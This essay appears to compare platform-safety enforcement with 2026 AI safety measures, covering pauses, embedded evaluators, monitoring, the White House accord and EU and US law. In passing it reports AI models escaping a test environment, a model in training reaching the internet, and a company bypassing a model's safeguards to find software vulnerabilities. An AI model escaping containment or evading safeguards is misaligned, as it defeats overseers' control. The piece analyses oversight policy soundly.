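The legal dispute was over whether Amazon was a "distributor", which has duties when a product is dangerous, or only a logistics provider, which transports goods for others. Amazon argued that it was a logistics provider and that it had already stopped the sales, warned the buyers and given them credit. In July 2024 the commission ruled unanimously that Amazon was a distributor of these goods because it did much more than transport them. The commission also found Amazon's warnings inadequate. In a final order in January 2025, it required Amazon to notify buyers again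 and offer refunds to those who destroyed or returned the products.

By then three and a half years had passed since the complaint. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order, arguing that the commission had stretched the law and had acted as both prosecutor and judge. Whatever the courts decide, a recall this slow will miss many of the products. Some buyers will have moved, and others will have thrown the detector away or still be relying on it.

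Injured customers can also sue the marketplace, but whether it is liable has depended on where they live. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned its buyer. The following year the Texas Supreme Court decided that Amazon was not legally the seller of a remote control whose battery a small child had swallowed. Both products came from independent sellers that used Amazon's warehouses. A marketplace that is liable in only some states has less reason to pay for better checks everywhere.

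The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess in advance the risk that they spread illegal products, and to reduce it. In October 2024 the European Commission opened a case against Temu, whose owner, PDD, received the largest of China's ghost-vendor fines. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that Temu had broken the law by basing its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of on its own marketplace. The Commission concluded from test purchases that customers were very likely to come across illegal products on the site, including baby toys and small electronics.

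A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to reply before any penalty. The penalty can reach 6% of its worldwide annual sales, a much larger threat than a fixed fine per violation. The finding concerned the quality of Temu's assessment and precautions, and did not include an estimate of how many people the products had injured.

Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought 19 toys from Temu and reported in 2024 that none fully complied with EU rules and that 18 posed a safety risk. The toys were probably not a random sample, because the association represents established toymakers that lose sales to Temu, and someone looking for dangerous toys will know which ones to pick. If the sample had been random, the result would give 95% confidence that at least 85% of Temu's toys broke the rules, since 0.85^19 is about 0.05.

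Test purchases could become the best measure of whether any of these cases made products safer. An agency could buy 500 randomly chosen products from a marketplace every year, test them and publish the share that fail. That failure rate would not depend, as injury counts do, on victims knowing what hurt them. It would also be hard for the marketplace to influence, unlike the company's own reports, as long as the buyers stayed anonymous. If the rate fell after a ruling against Amazon or Temu but did not fall similarly at other marketplaces, that would be fairly strong evidence that liability makes products safer.

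### How the fixes compare

The table also includes two fixes from earlier cases, the dropping of the ten-minute delivery promise in India and California's permits for driverless taxis. It leaves out giving each local market to a single firm, which some countries do for car inspections but which has not been tried in any of these platform markets.

| Fix | Still in force? | Obeyed when competition returns? | Less measured harm? |
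|---|---|---|---|
| Fines per ghost vendor and Order 123 | Yes | Not yet tested in a price war; ghost vendors remained after two months | No published count |
| Electronic licences and three-way match | Yes, as a pilot in August 2026 | Not yet tested, but harder to skip than a manual check | No published results |
| Limits on delivery subsidies | Draft published in June 2026 | Not yet tested | No evidence on food safety |
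| Hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Yes, since 1998 | Yes, though high scores may partly reflect lenient inspectors | The reported 20% fall in admissions did not hold up |
| London's short licences for Uber | Licensing continues, with longer terms | Partly: Uber fixed its identity fault, but Ola then broke similar rules | Impostors lost their main method; effect on assaults unknown |
| Closure and redesign of DiDi Hitch | Closure ended in 2019; some limits later relaxed | Unclear | No comparable figures |
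| Amazon's duties as a distributor | Ordered in January 2025; Amazon sued to overturn them | Unclear | No evidence yet |
| EU case against Temu | Preliminary finding in July 2025 | Unclear | Test purchases found illegal products, but there is no before-and-after comparison |
| Dropped ten-minute delivery promise in India | Slogan dropped, but companies still compete on speed | Doubtful | No published figures |
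| Driverless-taxi permits in California | Yes | Yes: the state suspended Cruise in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in 2026, each while it was expanding | Removes a risky service at once; long-term effect unknown |

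## How do the fixes now applied to AI compare?

Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine AI developers and keep their models off its market, and in June the US government restricted two new models. Among the platform fixes, these powers most resemble London's short licences for Uber and California's permits for driverless taxis, which have the best records. Most other AI measures depend on developers' consent. Developers can rewrite their safety promises, decide when to end a pause and redact parts of what inspectors publish. Nearly all the AI measures are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm.

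### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, bars the release of a model with a "High" capability, such as giving novices real help with biological weapons, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards while the model is still in development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

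The 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

The clause makes some sense, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. A conditional promise can also encourage restraint, because a rival that stays careful knows OpenAI has promised to do the same. That works only if developers can see each other's safeguards, which they mostly can't.

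Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its policy commitment, in place since 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the commitment with promises of regular risk reports, published safety goals and more outside review.

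DiDi also relaxed its own limits on Hitch while rivals were taking its customers, but outsiders could only guess whether competition was the reason. Anthropic said openly that competition was one reason it dropped its commitment to pause. That statement is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments at AI companies. It doesn't show that Anthropic released an unsafe model, and Anthropic has since published reports it promised, which outsiders can check. But the commitment to pause fails the first test of a fix that held, because it is no longer in force.

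### OpenAI's two pauses

Six months later, OpenAI paused. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. Models had broken out of a test environment in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

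OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a model in training gained limited internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the timing. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The work stopped after about two and a half hours.

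In August OpenAI had described a stricter rule for its most serious alerts. Staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI may not have counted the September alert among these. If it did, staff missed the deadline by about two hours, less than five weeks after the company announced the rule.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, addresses this delay. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. A monitoring system automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. A central control system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers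 did not build a stop function into their own programs.

The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35 seconds. Most of the delay in September came after a person started checking, and a faster switch does not help while people are still deciding whether to use it. OpenAI's strongest models also try to break through the containment, which should reveal some weaknesses before a model in training finds them.

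The new safeguards are expensive, though. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, or about $200 million on $1 billion of computing. A Chinese delivery platform saves almost nothing by turning off its electronic licence check, but an AI company could save a lot by monitoring less. The monitoring rule is therefore harder to maintain than the licence check when competition intensifies.

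Like DiDi's closure of Hitch, the pauses removed a danger while they lasted and left rivals free to continue. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, but it let outsiders investigate what had gone wrong in July. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, both published their own reports.

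OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delay, but the pauses do not seem to have deterred investors. During the second pause, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Pausing may also have helped it compete for staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A delivery platform can replace most of its couriers, but a company that needs a few hundred scarce researchers has to take their opinions seriously.

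### Amodei's call to slow down

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of its central proposals was for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

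In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy can destroy an agreement to slow down. The proposal addresses this problem because an evaluator who can see the training runs would notice a company speeding up long before it launched anything.

Rivals endorsed the general idea more readily than any specific limit. By August the frontier developers had signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, interprets pacing as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not as a fixed delay. On September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to evaluators.

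By the end of November, OpenAI was asking for shared rules as well. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each agreed level of ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, much the same reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its commitment to pause. But the plan does not define the first level or what a company would have to do to pass. Anthropic's delay of its next model and its request that Congress consider a waiting period became public on December 1.

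### The White House accord

The government's answer was lighter. On September 29, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release.
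2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and hears from the auditors directly.

The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord also sets no limit on how fast they develop or release models. In Gan's racing model, a common rule made catastrophe less likely by reducing companies' effort on capability research, which the accord does not limit.

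Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began breaking into outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI's problem was that executives dismissed warnings, not that too few people were checking. The accord's second layer does not protect anyone if executives ignore the internal team's findings, although the fourth layer gives that team another route to the board.

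The closest parallel among platform companies is the assurance that Indian delivery companies gave their labour minister about ten-minute delivery. The accord covers more of how a company operates, since the Indian companies agreed only to change their advertising. But in both cases the companies met a senior politician, agreed to terms they found acceptable and faced no stated consequence for breaking the agreement.

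The accord may have had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned it when they announced their outside evaluators that autumn. But Amodei and Altman had each promised such access before the accord existed, so it may only have made those promises harder to abandon. A better test would be whether the other signatories bring in auditors with similar access.

### Inspectors inside the companies

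Six people from METR began working inside Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can look at the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate.

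On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work on its systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

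Embedded evaluators may catch problems that arise long before a release, as the July incident did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the risk may also lie in a company's procedures, for example if its monitors don't cover every use of a model. Nobody can discover such a gap by questioning the finished product.

Their value to the public depends partly on who controls the reports.

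| Arrangement | Can the company block the report? | What can it redact? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, earlier terms | Yes | Any part | METR saw only Anthropic's own risk report |
| METR at Anthropic, new terms | No | Any non-public information | METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether it mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No veto reported | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo must confirm what employees say, or get OpenAI to, before publishing it |
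| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for results on models used only inside the company | Non-public information, on request | OpenAI decides how much further access to give |

Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of part of its August risk report, but it neither blocked nor redacted anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto under the new terms. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

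The first review was based only on Anthropic's own document, while the second used internal data about how much AI speeds up the company's research, so the redactions do not mean Anthropic became more secretive. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. This may be true, and in a race it would be a safety reason to withhold them. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, which they know because METR had the right to tell them.

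The inspection also produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That conclusion is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators are useful, because an outside tester with a week's access to a finished model could hardly have reached it.

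The terms at OpenAI are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the model mainly responsible for the July incident was internal and OpenAI did not plan to release it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but the public will not. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It is not taking payment for the work.

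Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible organisations but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise.

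Gyges makes the more basic objection that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Evaluators' ties to AI companies may matter less than their lack of authority, since METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests that METR is willing to criticise its host. But developers still choose their evaluators, which puts pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with them. Even evaluators that refuse payment, as Transluce does, face this pressure because they need developers to give them access. A government or an industry body could instead assign evaluators to AI companies, much as it could assign drivers to inspection stations.

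The closest comparison from platform markets is the independent reviewer who reported on Uber in London. But Uber could have lost its licence over bad reports, whereas AI developers have no such licence to lose.

### When the US government held back a model

In June 2026 the US government came close to acting as a licensing authority. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9. Three days later, a government directive barred everyone except US citizens from using Fable 5 or Mythos, the version without its safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and have it search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

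Anthropic then worked with officials on a system to detect and block such attempts, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners before releasing it more widely.

This was faster than any regulator's response in the platform cases. Anthropic fixed a specific fault and regained permission 18 days after the directive, whereas London's dispute with Uber over false driver photographs lasted most of a year. The fault was also revealed without an accident. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models, so the case somewhat supports the idea that competitors can help police each other.

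The weakness was that nobody outside the government knew what standard it was applying. Anthropic called the workaround narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If so, the government took one company's product off the market for a fault it tolerated in others. Transport for London was more consistent, refusing Ola a licence for failures similar to Uber's. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a consistent process. According to Axios, a federal review process existed by August, but it was voluntary and its details were not public.

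### What European law adds

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), it can evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's access to the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The rules apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

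On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the test incidents as early as that month. The investigations would be an important test of the law, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers apply only once a model is on sale, but the worst containment failures of 2026 occurred before release.

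The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is narrower and easier to check. Since December 2, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect about 11 months after the scandal over Grok's images. The Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices, reach 7% of worldwide turnover. Inspectors can test for a violation by uploading a volunteer's photograph and requesting a sexual image. They don't have to prove what the company knew, which was the difficult part of the Chinese ghost-vendor case. It is too early to know whether such images have become rarer.

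A third European measure, a revised directive on product liability, works through the courts. EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect if the case is too technical for the victim to prove it.

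This could have made cases like those over ChatGPT and suicide easier to bring, but the directive applies only to products that go on sale after the deadline. The directive also helps bystanders, since the injured person does not have to be a customer. The Amazon cases depended on whether Amazon counted as the seller. The directive settles part of that question, because it can make a marketplace liable when customers would reasonably think the product came from the marketplace itself.

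The directive does not cover purely financial losses, and it exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business. Like any liability rule, it also works better when a chatbot harms one user than when a catastrophe causes more damage than the company could pay for.

### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

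This makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If xAI had broken its honesty limit in 2026 instead of 2025, the state might have been able to act, provided the limit was part of the framework the law requires. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and explains it. Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the California and EU requirements. It applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for OpenAI's internal practices and goes beyond what the law requires. Separating the two documents may just make compliance clearer, but it could also make the more ambitious promises harder to enforce in court.

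The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover and a far smaller share for OpenAI. Chinese regulators got around a similarly low cap by counting each ghost vendor separately, but California can't do quite the same because a developer releases only a few frontier models a year. The law may work mainly by embarrassing violators and giving employees somewhere to report violations.

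Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ mainly in how much a developer would have to do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
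- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the way London licenses Uber.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast abilities grow.

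The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would come closest to the bank supervisors Amodei described, because they would answer to the government. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the 16 months OpenAI took to go from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.6 (February 2025 to June 2026). None of the proposals is law, and each would need President Trump's signature or a veto override.

### Who verifies, and what happens on a breach?

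| Measure | Closest platform fix | Who verifies? | What follows a breach? | Does it bind every rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | DiDi's limits on Hitch | Mostly the developer | Criticism, and sometimes a fine under SB 53 | No, each company writes its own |
| OpenAI's pauses | Closure of DiDi Hitch | OpenAI | No set penalty | No |
| White House accord | India's ten-minute assurances | An outside auditor | No penalty | No, only six signatories |
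| Embedded assessors | Independent reviewer for Uber in London | Evaluators, within agreed access | Bad publicity | No |
| US limits on releases, June 2026 | California's suspension of Cruise | Federal officials | Loss of access to customers | No, decided case by case |
| EU AI Act | EU case against Temu | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, or restricted sales | Yes, within the EU market |
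| EU nudification ban | Removal of ghost vendors | Regulators | Fine of up to 7% of turnover | Yes, within the EU market |
| EU product liability | Lawsuits against Amazon | Courts, after someone is hurt | Compensation | Nearly, with an exception for some open-source software |
| SB 53 | China's old capped fine | California's attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | No, its main duties cover only large developers |
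| Bills in Congress | London's licences | A new federal regulator | The government could block a model | Not yet law |

### Are the measures too weak?

The fixes now applied to AI seem to be mostly voluntary. If OpenAI ended its embedded assessments, Altman would have broken a public promise but probably no law. The measures that competition is most likely to erode, such as spending a fifth more on computing to monitor models, are also mostly voluntary. Axios quotes Freedman as saying that the length and thoroughness of the companies' efforts will depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

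The past year also offers some evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused twice without a regulator's order, and Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion it presumably did not welcome. Both companies were preparing to go public, which may have made a reputation for safety more valuable. But the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when customers, employees and politicians were paying attention. Domino's and DiDi also acted quickly after their scandals. A better test of the voluntary measures will come when a rival is about to launch a stronger model and there has been no incident for a year.

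### Would heavier rules do more harm?

One objection is that expensive rules protect the companies that can afford them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argues that monitoring costs will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. The signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and established firms might choose standards that favor them.

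A rule favours large companies more when its cost doesn't grow with the business. If monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, it does so for small and large developers alike, although a start-up may find it harder to raise the money. But a compliance team that costs $5 million a year takes 5% of revenue at a company that earns $100 million and 0.05% at one that earns $10 billion. SB 53 deals with this by applying its main duties only above a revenue threshold, but a small company could train a dangerous model before its revenue reaches that level.

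A more serious objection is that strict rules could let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its commitment to pause. Gan's calculation gives the argument some support, because it finds that rivals slow down only a little when one careful company does. An American law also would not stop a Chinese company from releasing a powerful open-weight model.

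But the argument is much stronger against a pause by one company than against a rule that binds every company selling in a market. California's suspension of Cruise, for example, favoured the more cautious Waymo. The EU's rules could have a similar effect if the Commission enforces them evenly, because a developer that skipped the required safety work would risk losing European customers to developers that had done it. The rules would not stop a developer willing to give up those customers, or a government that cared more about military power than sales. How much a national rule can improve safety therefore depends on how far behind the developers outside its reach are and whether they can use the delay to catch up.
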